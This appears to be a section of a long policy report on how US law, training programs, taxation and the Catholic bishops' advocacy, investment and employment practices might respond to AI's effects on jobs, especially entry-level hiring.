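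California's new law is more specific. It requires employers to disclose when AI or other automation caused a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part", according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026). The notice must give the number of jobs affected, the tasks the technology will take over and the type of system. The state will publish a summary every quarter. The law keeps the existing 60-day notice period, coverage thresholds and penalties, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*.

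Governor Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, gives July 2027 as its start date, but the law's text sets no date, and California laws normally take effect on the January 1 after signing. Newsom also signed a law that bars employers from relying only on AI to discipline or dismiss someone (Governor of California, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). That law restores a central part of the "No Robo Bosses" bill he vetoed in 2025.

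The June version of SB 951 would have done more for young people. Employers would have had to tell the state when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. The bill would also have covered independent contractors and given displaced workers at larger employers first claim on other openings. Unions backed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it. Legislators dropped all three provisions and instead ordered a state report on AI and hiring, due by January 1, 2028.

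In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner have proposed wider reporting. The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) would require public companies and federal agencies to report four numbers each quarter:

- people laid off substantially because of AI;
- people hired because of AI;
- recently occupied positions left unfilled because of AI;
- people in retraining because of AI.

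The Labor Department would decide which private companies must also report. The third number would cover some of the lost hiring that layoff rules miss, but only where someone recently held the job. A growing company that would once have added 50 junior jobs but now adds none would have nothing to report. The bill also sets no penalty for false or missing answers.

The Senate referred the bill to committee in November 2025. Representatives Steven Horsford, Sara Jacobs and James Moylan introduced a House version in June 2026, according to Horsford's *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (2026). Neither had become law by early December, and both will lapse when this Congress ends in January.

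GovAI's brief *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. At a July 2026 Senate hearing, the economist Liya Palagashvili proposed adding workers' occupations to the wage records that employers already file (Roll Call, *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts*, 2026). Economists could then see which jobs were shrinking and compare firms that use AI with firms that don't. This is a better way to measure what happens to beginners than another checkbox, because it doesn't depend on employers' explanations for layoffs.

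### Jobs that disappear without a layoff

Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026 that companies attributed to AI, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That averages about 5,000 a month, while US employers usually lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. But the count includes only announced layoffs that companies linked to AI, so it leaves out hiring freezes, unadvertised vacancies and teams that shrink as people leave.

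Suppose an insurer has 100 junior clerks, and 20 of them quit or are promoted each year. If it hires no replacements for two years, 40 junior jobs disappear. Because the insurer has laid off nobody, it doesn't have to give layoff notice and adds nothing to Goldman's total. The Stanford payroll researchers found that firms have mostly adjusted this way, by hiring fewer young people.

Using its model, Goldman estimated that as of June 2026 AI was reducing employment in affected industries by a net of about 11,000 jobs a month, more than twice the average number of announced layoffs. The two figures come from different methods, so the gap between them doesn't measure how many people were never hired, but it suggests that announcements are a poor guide to AI's total effect on employment.

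Monthly counts of job cuts attributed to AI are erratic. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 in May 2026 and 1,265 in October. The swing probably reflects a few large announcements and the reasons companies chose to give, since AI did not become less capable over those months.

### Paying employers to hire, or limiting automation

A hiring subsidy deals more directly with the lack of first jobs. The government pays part of a new worker's wages or cuts the employer's taxes. The usual objection is that firms collect the money for people they would have hired anyway. If firms receive a $5,000 credit for each of 100 hires but would have made 90 of those hires without it, each extra job costs the government $50,000.

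Better design can reduce this waste. In *The Effectiveness of Hiring Credits* (2019), Pierre Cahuc, Stéphane Carcillo and Thomas Le Barbanchon studied a French credit for small firms that hired low-wage workers during the Great Recession. The credit increased employment, largely because it was temporary and unexpected and because wages could not easily rise to absorb it. The economists estimated that a permanent credit would have cost much more per job.

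Sweden tried a longer-lasting tax cut, lowering employers' payroll tax on workers up to age 26 from 31% to about 15%. *Payroll Taxes, Firm Behavior, and Rent Sharing* (2019), by Emmanuel Saez, Benjamin Schoefer and David Seim, found that the cut raised young people's employment rate by two to three percentage points. Most of the gain came from young workers keeping their jobs longer rather than from new hiring. A US subsidy aimed at first jobs should therefore depend on a firm adding junior staff, which is harder to verify than a worker's age.

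Limits on automation protect particular jobs, as the dockworkers' ban on fully automated port equipment does. In low-wage work, New Jersey keeps gas station attendants employed by still forbidding drivers to pump their own gas. Customers pay for that labor, and the law does not make attendants' jobs better paid or more secure. A general limit on AI would be harder to write because an employer can use the same software to replace a clerk or to help one.

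A bill in New York's legislature would let firms automate but require them to help the workers affected. Employers with at least 50 full-time employees in the state would have to give those workers 90 days of continued employment or equivalent wages, or a place in a retraining program. Willful violators could pay up to $10,000 a day. The bill's requirements are close to the employment and retraining measures that Leo XIV wants employers to adopt alongside AI. But like other protections for existing staff, they could make a cautious employer slower to hire.

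### Broad public training programs

The United States has paid for job training for decades, and researchers have tested several programs by randomly choosing which applicants could enroll. Broad programs have shown modest results. *The Benefits and Costs of JTPA Title II-A Programs* (1997), by Howard Bloom and colleagues, followed about 20,000 people who applied for training or job-search help under a federal program of the 1980s and 1990s. Access to the program raised adults' earnings by roughly $1,000 over 30 months but produced no measurable gain for young people who had left school.

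Kenneth Fortson and colleagues tested a successor program in *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2017). They assigned nearly 36,000 people in 28 local areas to different levels of help. Intensive help from employment counselors increased earnings, but adding access to training funds produced no detectable further gain within 30 months. Many people without those funds found training elsewhere, so the trial compared more training with less. Some courses may also take longer to raise earnings.

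Job Corps, a mostly residential program for disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24, offers much more support. In *Does Job Corps Work?* (2008), Peter Schochet, John Burghardt and Sheena McConnell describe a trial with about 15,000 applicants. Participants earned more for a few years, but the gains then faded for most of them, lasting only for those who had joined between 20 and 24. The program cost about $16,500 a person in 1990s prices, which was more than it returned overall, though it may have been worth the money for the older group.

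### Training for particular industries

Sector programs train people for jobs that local employers need to fill. Staff screen applicants, teach skills that employers recognize and help graduates find work. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed the main randomized trials in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022) and found earnings gains of roughly 12% to 34% after training. Graduates gained mostly by moving into better-paid occupations and industries, not simply by working more.

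| Program | People in the trial | Effect on earnings | Cost per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance | About 2,600 low-income adults at four training providers | Large gains at Per Scholas, which taught computer support, and mixed results elsewhere | $5,200 to $6,700 |
| Project QUEST | 410 adults in San Antonio, mostly preparing for health care jobs | About $5,000 a year more after nine years | About $10,500 |
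| Year Up | About 2,500 people aged 18 to 24 in several large cities | Roughly $7,000 to $8,000 a year more in later years | About $28,000 |

Year Up is the most relevant program for young people looking for office work. Students spend six months in class and six months as interns, with a stipend throughout. Employers paid more than half the cost because they wanted the interns. The internship also lets companies judge beginners on six months of work as well as a résumé.

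These programs screen applicants before the lottery and often admit only a small share. The trials therefore measure the effect on people who have the required basic skills and enough free time to attend. Someone who reads poorly or has no childcare may need other help first.

Also, no trial has yet tested whether these training programs produce the same gains in a job market with current AI. Year Up and Per Scholas achieved their results by preparing people for computer support, finance and other office jobs, which are now among the occupations most exposed to AI. Project QUEST's health care jobs involve more physical work and may be safer. A program that tracks employers' needs can also change its courses as those needs change.

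Graduates of training programs may also take openings that other applicants would have filled. Bruno Crépon and colleagues tested for this kind of effect in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013). They varied the share of young, educated job seekers in 235 French areas who got intensive help finding work. Those who got help found stable jobs faster, but partly at the expense of those who did not, especially where jobs were scarce. If AI reduces the total number of junior jobs, training alone will mainly change who gets them.

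Expanding the best programs would also be expensive. At Year Up's cost per person, training 100,000 people would cost $2.8 billion. It would also require 100,000 internships, which employers might be unwilling to offer.

### Can workers exposed to AI retrain?

In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Benjamin Hyman and colleagues examined more than 1.6 million periods of training in federally funded programs between 2012 and 2023. They compared people who had trained with similar people who had received only job-search help.

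Workers from occupations highly exposed to AI earned substantially more after training, although their gains were 25% smaller than those of less exposed workers. Among the exposed workers, those who trained for jobs that use AI heavily gained 29% less than those who chose more general training. The researchers judged that people in 25% to 40% of occupations could raise their pay by moving to more AI-intensive work.

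This result is more encouraging than that of the large federal trial, but the study's design is weaker. People who choose training may be more determined or have better prospects than those who only want help with their job search, and matching on past earnings cannot fully remove such differences. Most of the data also come from before employers used language models. Still, the study gives a reason to doubt the popular advice that everyone at risk from AI should learn to work with it, since a displaced clerk, for example, may do better by training as a dental assistant.

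### Apprenticeships and short courses

An apprentice has a paid job from the start, learns from experienced workers and takes related classes. This suits beginners because it teaches the practical knowledge that language models are worst at reproducing. Apprenticeships also give employers a reason to keep training junior workers.

*An Effectiveness Assessment and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Registered Apprenticeship in 10 States* (2012), by Debbie Reed and colleagues, compared people who had completed different amounts of an apprenticeship. In the sixth year after enrolling, participants earned about $6,600 more than similar people who had not taken part. Government spent only several hundred dollars on each apprentice because employers paid the wages and most of the training costs. The study was not randomized, so some of the difference in earnings may come from the kind of person who stays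 in an apprenticeship.

Many apprenticeships are in construction, and women hold fewer than one in six apprenticeships, although they are more likely than men to work in office jobs exposed to AI. Demand for building trades is strong now. Goldman estimates that construction jobs tied to data centers have risen 319,000 above the normal trend since 2022. That work ends when a building is finished, but a trained electrician can move on to other projects.

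Short courses are cheaper and easier to expand. Since July 2026, low-income students have been able to use Pell grants, the main federal grants for college students, for job training that lasts from eight to just under 15 weeks. People with a bachelor's degree can qualify too. A state's governor must approve each program, which must have completion and job placement rates of at least 70%.

The grants removed one obstacle, but earlier evidence gives little reason to expect higher pay. *The Effects of Expanding Pell Grant Eligibility for Short Occupational Training Programs* describes randomized trials of similar grants that the US Department of Education ran in the 2010s. Offering the grants increased course enrollment and completion but did not raise employment or earnings. The new completion and placement rules are stricter and may keep out the worst programs, but they could also lead colleges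 to favor students who would have found work without a course.

### Wage insurance and unemployment benefits

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone loses a job and takes another at lower pay. A federal program for workers hurt by trade offered it to people aged 50 and over who earned no more than $50,000 in the new job. It covered half the lost pay for up to two years, with a total limit of $10,000. A worker who went from $50,000 to $38,000 would have received $6,000 in the first year and $4,000 in the second. The program stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022.

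The main argument for wage insurance is that people return to work sooner and so lose less income. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and below a program's age limit. Eligible workers spent less time without jobs and earned more in total over the following years. They estimated that the program paid for itself through higher taxes and lower benefit payments.

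Critics worry that wage insurance encourages people to accept bad jobs and lets employers offer lower wages. A Canadian trial in the 1990s raised full-time employment only slightly. Wage insurance would best suit experienced workers, who have the most pay to lose. Goldman found that workers aged 35 and older suffer the most after AI-related layoffs (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*).

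Unemployment insurance has the same gap for people starting their careers, because workers usually need recent earnings to qualify. Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill in October 2026 that would double the duration of benefits to 52 weeks if unemployment jumped, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). The extension would help laid-off cashiers and clerks through a recession, but not a graduate who had never held a steady job. It would also do little in a slow decline in hiring that barely changed the unemployment rate.

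### Labor's share of income

Fabre's request about power also concerns who receives the income from new technology. Workers can claim more of it through bargaining, and governments can redistribute it through taxes or ownership. In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, which is all the income people and companies earn from production in the country. The International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) that 2026 could be the first full year since 1929 in which that share is below half.

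Workers' share of income can fall while their pay rises. If total income grows from $100 to $105 and pay grows from $50 to $52, workers have more money, but their share drops from 50% to 49.5%. Even a small drop matters, since one percentage point of US income is more than $300 billion a year.

The figure does not show whether AI is responsible for the decline. Labor's share was about 56% in 2000 and fell for years before ChatGPT appeared. Economists have blamed that earlier decline on foreign competition, weaker unions, older forms of automation and the growth of highly profitable companies with few employees. Gross domestic income also includes tariffs, sales taxes and the wear on buildings and equipment, so labor's share can change for reasons that have little to do with bargaining between workers and owners.

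AI's direct effect on jobs also looks too small to explain the decline in labor's share of income. Only 5% of firms in Census Bureau data reported any effect of AI on their employment, and as many reported gains as losses, according to SIEPR. AI could still lower labor's share in another way. Companies are buying enormous numbers of chips that quickly wear out or become obsolete, and the cost of replacing them counts in gross domestic income even if the chips replace no workers.

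### Taxes on capital and AI

US tax law gives employers a reason to prefer machines. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that the effective tax rate was 25% to 34% on labor but about 5% on equipment and software. If a clerk and a program cost the same before tax for the same work, the program may be cheaper after tax. Raising taxes on capital or lowering payroll taxes would remove that advantage without requiring anyone to define AI.

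The main argument against higher capital taxes is that they discourage all investment, including in equipment that makes workers safer or more productive. Firms would then have less reason to raise pay. Cutting payroll taxes avoids this problem, but the government has to replace the lost revenue, much of which pays for Social Security and Medicare.

Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in August 2026 with Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, according to his *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). It would tax tokens, the small units of text that a language model processes, if AI caused mass unemployment. The revenue would pay for work in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care, according to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026). Senator Mark Kelly's bill would instead have the companies that benefit most from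 AI support a trust fund for workers and job seekers, according to his *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026).

Casar's approach would raise money when many people needed work, and it would pay for jobs that language models cannot do. But tokens are a poor measure of harm, because a student who studies with a chatbot may use as many as a company that has replaced a clerk. A tax on profits would better target the companies that gain.

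A temporary tax on automation is easier to justify than a permanent one. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles modeled an economy in which older workers can no longer change occupations. The best policy in their model was to tax robots until those workers retired. Young people gained less from the tax because they could still choose other careers, and the conclusion depends on those careers being available.

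### Shared ownership

Another response is to make more people owners, so that they benefit if more income goes to owners. John Paul II cautiously supported this in *Laborem Exercens*, where he listed joint ownership, profit sharing and shareholding by workers among proposals that deserved attention. A company can give its employees shares, or a government can invest in many companies and pay dividends to everyone.

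Employee ownership lets workers benefit when automation raises profits, and it can give them a vote in company decisions. But a worker whose job and savings depend on the same company can lose both at once. Employee ownership also leaves out people the company never hired, and the most profitable AI companies employ few of the workers their products affect.

A public fund could include them. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil-funded investments since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent years. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022) that the payments did not reduce overall employment, although part-time work increased. Without Alaska's oil revenue, a national fund would need taxes, borrowing or shares from AI companies, and would take many years to pay a dividend large enough to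 replace even a low wage.

### What a 23-year-old would get

Dana is 23 and lives in Sacramento. She left community college without a degree and works 20 hours a week in a café at $18 an hour, or $18,720 a year. She wants an office job. A local insurer used to hire ten claims assistants every summer. This year it bought AI software and hired two, though it laid nobody off.

| Measure | What it would give Dana |
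|---|---|
| Layoff notice | Nothing, because she has not lost a job |
| California's reports on AI layoffs | Nothing directly, and the insurer has no layoff to report |
| A hiring subsidy | A better chance of an offer, if the money persuades the insurer to take on a third assistant |
| Limits on automation | A possible opening, if they stop the insurer from using the software |
| A program like Year Up | A stipend, training and an internship, if she is admitted |
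| An apprenticeship | Paid work and training, if a local employer has a place |
| A short-course Pell grant | Help with tuition for an approved course, but not a wage |
| Wage insurance | Nothing, because she has no higher wage to insure |
| Longer unemployment benefits | Nothing while she keeps her café job |
| A tax on AI | Perhaps a publicly funded job in child care or construction |
| A public dividend | Perhaps $1,000 a year, which would cover less than a month's rent on many apartments |

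Dana's best options are sector training and an apprenticeship, because both connect her to an employer. If neither is available nearby, a short course in health care is probably safer than one in general office skills. A friend with a bachelor's degree would be ineligible for Year Up but could still apply for the Pell grant.

A subsidy or a public jobs program could help Dana without requiring her to retrain, but either would need new laws. For now, she could ask the college how many of last year's students found work in the field and what they earned. A course that qualifies for the new grants has to meet a placement standard, so the college should be able to tell her.

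## How the bishops' words can take effect

There is no sign so far that Fabre's statement has changed anyone's job. A bishop cannot order a warehouse to change its schedules, so the statement depends on legislators, parishioners, grant recipients and investors to act on it. The conference has lobbied Congress on AI, but the bill it pushed for in September 2026 concerned children, not workers. As an investor, the conference has been more specific about work. Bishops have the most direct power over jobs in the Church's own schools and offices, though some Catholic employers have resisted unions.

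### Lobbying Congress

The conference's requests to Congress on AI and work are general. In their June 2025 letter, the six chairmen called their recommendations "a modest initial reflection", as quoted in The Tablet's *Long Before Pope Leo’s Encyclical, Bishops Tackled AI Implementation* (2026). The USCCB's Committee on Communications supports a regulatory framework covering AI's effect on employment, according to the conference's one-page summary of positions, which doesn't name a bill that would create one.

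The bishops have been more precise about children. In July 2025, two of their committees wrote to Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal to support the Kids Online Safety Act, citing it by its Senate number (USCCB, 2025). On September 16, 2026, nine days after Labor Day, more than a dozen bishops went to the Capitol to promote the act and ask for AI guardrails. Members of Congress were about to leave Washington until after the November elections, according to *In AI guardrails push, US bishops advocate for Kids Online Safety Act* (Scanlon, 2026).

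Naming a bill lets bishops ask senators for something specific, such as co-sponsoring it, and check later whether they did. Fabre could have named the Hawley-Warner bill on reporting AI layoffs, which was already before the Senate. The conference does not appear to have taken a position on that bill.

The bishops' new AI task force may help their words take effect. USCCB's *U.S. Bishops’ Administrative Committee Establishes a Task Force on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists workers, families and vulnerable people among the groups the task force should protect. The task force also has to deal with religious liberty and democratic institutions. In November its chairman, Bishop Cantú, promised to keep "monitoring labor impacts and advocating for workers", according to Associated Press' *US Catholic bishops' new AI task force urges regulation and worker protections* (2026).

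Cantú has admitted that bishops "don't know much" about technology, though he says they are learning quickly. Charles Camosy, a bioethicist and one of the task force's three academic consultants, told the Associated Press that he mostly contributes concerns about health care. Someone who has negotiated a contract on workplace software would be a useful addition to the task force.

### State legislatures and parishes

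In most states, the bishops have a Catholic conference that lobbies the legislature. This lobbying is promising because states have passed most of the recent laws on AI in hiring. Testimony from a state conference on AI and work is hard to find, but some may exist in individual states' records.

Bishops in Maryland, Delaware and Washington, D.C., chose to teach through a pastoral letter. *The Face of Christ in a Digital Age* urges Christians to consider how to live the Gospel as AI spreads, Catholic News Agency reports in *Bishops warn artificial intelligence ‘can never replicate the soul’*.

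The USCCB has a leaflet for a wider audience, *10 Essential Steps for Keeping Artificial Intelligence at the Service of Humanity*. The third step is "Promote the Dignity of Work", and others concern transparency, accountability and human responsibility for decisions. The steps are headings with no explanation, so a restaurant owner could not learn from them whether to give staff two weeks' notice of their shifts.

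Parish teaching could still reach that owner, who can post schedules earlier without a new law. But many Catholics never hear what the Church teaches about work. The dignity of work and the rights of workers were the least known of seven principles of Catholic social teaching in a 2022 report from the Loyola Institute for Ministry in New Orleans, cited by Mayer (2026), executive director of the Catholic Labor Network.

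Mayer's group offers a study series on *Economic Justice for All*. Some Catholic writers also give concrete examples of how AI could affect workers. In August 2026, Stewart's *Labor Day in the age of Artificial Intelligence* described a worker wondering whether an algorithm would cut hours, reject an application or "measure every minute of the workday". It is unknown whether such teaching changes how Catholic managers treat their staff.

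### Grants to worker organizations

The bishops also fund groups that organize low-wage workers. The Catholic Campaign for Human Development, their domestic anti-poverty program, collects money in parishes each November and awards grants to community organizations. Fabre's committee oversees the program.

Farm work in Florida shows how a grant can eventually affect pay and working conditions. The campaign gave early grants to the Coalition of Immokalee Workers, which organizes tomato pickers. The coalition later persuaded large buyers, including McDonald's and Walmart, to join its Fair Food Program. Buyers pay a premium that goes toward workers' wages, and they stop buying from farms that commit serious violations. Workers can report problems to a complaint line, and auditors visit the farms. The grants were only one cause of this success, which also took many years of boycotts and marches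 by the coalition.

A worker center could use similar methods against an unfair scheduling system by collecting complaints from many workplaces and taking them to the software's largest customers. It is unclear whether the campaign has funded any work on AI. It also has less capacity since 2024, when the conference laid off staff in the department that ran it after several years of weak collections.

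### Catholic investors

On November 18, 2026, the bishops voted "overwhelmingly" for updated investment guidelines (Smith, 2026, *U.S. bishops address AI, young adults, pro-life priorities and immigration*). The Associated Press reported that, under the guidelines, the conference will not invest in companies whose AI technologies fail to safeguard human dignity and will encourage companies to support "workers displaced by automation". The guidelines affect more than the conference's own money because other Catholic institutions use them too.

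Refusing to invest keeps the conference from profiting from conduct it condemns, but it is unlikely to change a large company because another investor will buy the shares. In *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021), Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated that selling shares on ethical grounds had too little effect on companies' financing costs to alter their investment decisions. The rule is also hard to apply, since a strict reading could exclude any company whose data workers lack a living wage and a lenient one might exclude almost none.

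Investors who keep their shares can question managers and propose resolutions. Under US rules in 2025, someone who had held $2,000 of a company's shares for three years could usually put a request to a shareholder vote. For instance, a Catholic order could ask Amazon to publish warehouse injury rates from before and after a change in monitoring software.

Catholic sisters have used a shareholder resolution to address AI before. In 2019, the Sisters of St. Joseph of Brentwood, New York, asked Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to governments unless its board found that the technology did not contribute to human rights violations. The proposal won about 2% of the vote. Amazon suspended police use of the software a year later, during the protests over George Floyd's murder, and the protests probably mattered much more than the vote. Such resolutions are usually only advisory, and the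 founders of Meta and Alphabet hold enough votes to defeat any at their companies. Resolutions are mainly useful for getting a question in front of directors and reporters.

It is too early to look for results from the new guidelines. The first good evidence would be a list of the companies the conference has approached about displaced workers and how each company responded.

### The Church as an employer

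In the week of Fabre's statement, Mayer wrote that the Church "is not always the exemplary employer we would want it to be" on workers' rights. She quoted the bishops, who wrote in 1986 that the moral principles for any business apply to the Church and its institutions, and that "the Church should be exemplary".

Catholic employers differ widely in how they deal with unions. In *NLRB v. Catholic Bishop of Chicago* (1979), the Supreme Court ruled that federal labor law did not give the National Labor Relations Board authority over teachers in church-run schools. Unless state law gives those teachers bargaining rights, they can bargain collectively only if their employer agrees. The archdioceses of New York and Philadelphia do bargain with teachers' unions, which shows that bishops can choose whether to do so.

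Catholic universities have treated faculty unions in opposite ways. Georgetown University stayed neutral when its part-time faculty voted to unionize in 2013, and then negotiated a contract with them. Duquesne University in Pittsburgh fought a similar union in court for years and won in 2020. In September 2025, Loyola Marymount University in Los Angeles claimed a religious exemption and stopped bargaining with faculty who had already voted for a union. Universities that claim the exemption argue that government oversight of their faculty would interfere with their religious mission. That is a serious argument against a federal board's authority, but a university can still recognize a union voluntarily, as Georgetown's conduct shows.

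Pay is also lower in many church schools than in public ones. The National Center for Education Statistics put the average base salary of full-time teachers in 2020–21 at about $61,600 in public schools and $46,400 in private schools, a large share of which are Catholic. Catholic school leaders often say that higher salaries would mean higher tuition, which would shut out poorer families. Concern for fair pay and concern for poorer families both come from Catholic teaching, and a school with few donors may have no good way to satisfy both.

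Among Catholic employers, hospitals have the largest workforces. More than one in seven US patients are in Catholic hospitals on any day, the Catholic Health Association told the Associated Press. In 2009 the bishops' conference, the association and two labor organizations, the AFL-CIO and the Service Employees International Union, agreed on voluntary guidance for union organizing campaigns in Catholic hospitals. Under the guidance, hospitals and unions should give workers honest information and avoid pressuring them. Disputes have continued. In early 2025, nearly 5,000 employees of the Catholic health system Providence went on strike in Oregon for more than six weeks over pay, benefits and staffing. Providence said that it had made competitive offers and that patients needed its staff at work.

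Much less is publicly known about how Catholic employers use AI to manage people. Providence has used language models to sort patients' messages to doctors, which may spare staff some tedious work or reduce the need for clerks. Outsiders can't tell which without published staffing figures. The same is true of hiring software in dioceses and universities.

Bishops could act on Fabre's requests soonest in their own dioceses. A diocese could list the software it uses to hire or monitor staff and consult employees before buying more. It could also promise that someone with the power to reverse a decision will hear any appeal. A bishop has less control over a hospital system or a university with its own board, but can still ask its leaders to do the same. None of these steps requires Congress to act, and bishops would learn firsthand what it takes to meet their requests.

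### How the statement was received

Most of the readily available coverage of Fabre's statement comes from the Catholic press. Fraga, Arnold and The Catholic Herald's *USCCB urges Catholics to be ‘builders of communion’ in age of AI* summarized it accurately and without criticism. The Jesuit magazine *America* published Christian's report. A headline in Catholic Culture's *USCCB* highlighted Fabre's remark that the 1986 pastoral letter is still relevant.

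Fraga, Arnold and The Catholic Herald's reporter quoted no union leader, employer, economist or worker responding to Fabre. It is unclear whether any union or business group replied elsewhere. Mayer welcomed the statement, but she leads a Catholic organization and was mainly interested in what the Church should do next.

Fabre's statement gave outsiders little reason to respond because it names no bill. Business lobbies have no need to oppose it, and unions can't use it to win a vote. The Associated Press did cover the bishops' November assembly, where they had a task force, a plan to lobby and new investment rules to report.

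### What the 1986 letter achieved

*Economic Justice for All* had a much larger audience. A committee led by Archbishop Rembert Weakland of Milwaukee held hearings and published drafts for comment over two years. The bishops held back the first draft until after the November 1984 election so that it would not seem like a campaign document. Simon and Novak's lay commission published its defense of free enterprise days before the draft appeared, and the argument between the commission and the bishops made the national news.

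The effect on policy is harder to see. Three of the letter's recommendations had different fates:

- The bishops wanted families below the poverty line to pay no income tax. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 took millions of poor people off the tax rolls, but President Reagan signed it three weeks before the bishops adopted the letter.
- They wanted welfare to cover two-parent families as well as single parents. In 1988 Congress required every state to cover two-parent families if the main earner was unemployed. Governors and members of both parties had also pushed for welfare reform, so the bishops can claim only a share of the credit.
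- They wanted a national minimum for welfare benefits. Congress never created one. In 1996 it replaced the main welfare program with fixed grants to states, over the bishops' objections, and the 1988 requirement disappeared as well.

*As US bishops' 'Economic Justice for All' turns 40* (Heatherington, 2026) reports that most of the change the bishops urged in their 1986 letter has not happened. Ken Homan, a Jesuit brother and historian on the Catholic Labor Network's board, told Heatherington that the gap between rich and poor had grown since then. The richest 1% of households owned 31.7% of US wealth in the third quarter of 2025, the highest share since the Federal Reserve began tracking it in 1989. This suggests that a pastoral letter can do little against larger economic forces, though it doesn't show that the letter failed, since nobody knows what would have happened without it.

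The letter has had more lasting influence inside the Church. Forty years later, Fabre cites it as a guide and Mayer uses it to judge Catholic employers. Fabre's five paragraphs, which the bishops never debated or voted on, will probably have less influence unless the task force turns them into specific requests.

### Pope Leo's call for institutions

On October 30, 2026, Leo XIV told AI researchers at a Vatican meeting that people already know many of the ethical principles for AI and now need institutions that can put them into practice. He called this challenge perhaps the most urgent, according to the text in Marcus (2026), in *Report from the Vatican*. The Pontifical Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, co-sponsored the meeting.

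The pope asked for shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability. Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race* (2026) also reported that he wanted people to be able to challenge decisions about AI and obtain remedies for harm. Fabre's September requests had not included remedies.

Leo was thinking mainly of international bodies, and none of his five points dealt with employment. But New York City's weak enforcement of its law on hiring software supports his argument, because rejected applicants there needed competent inspectors more than another statement of principle.
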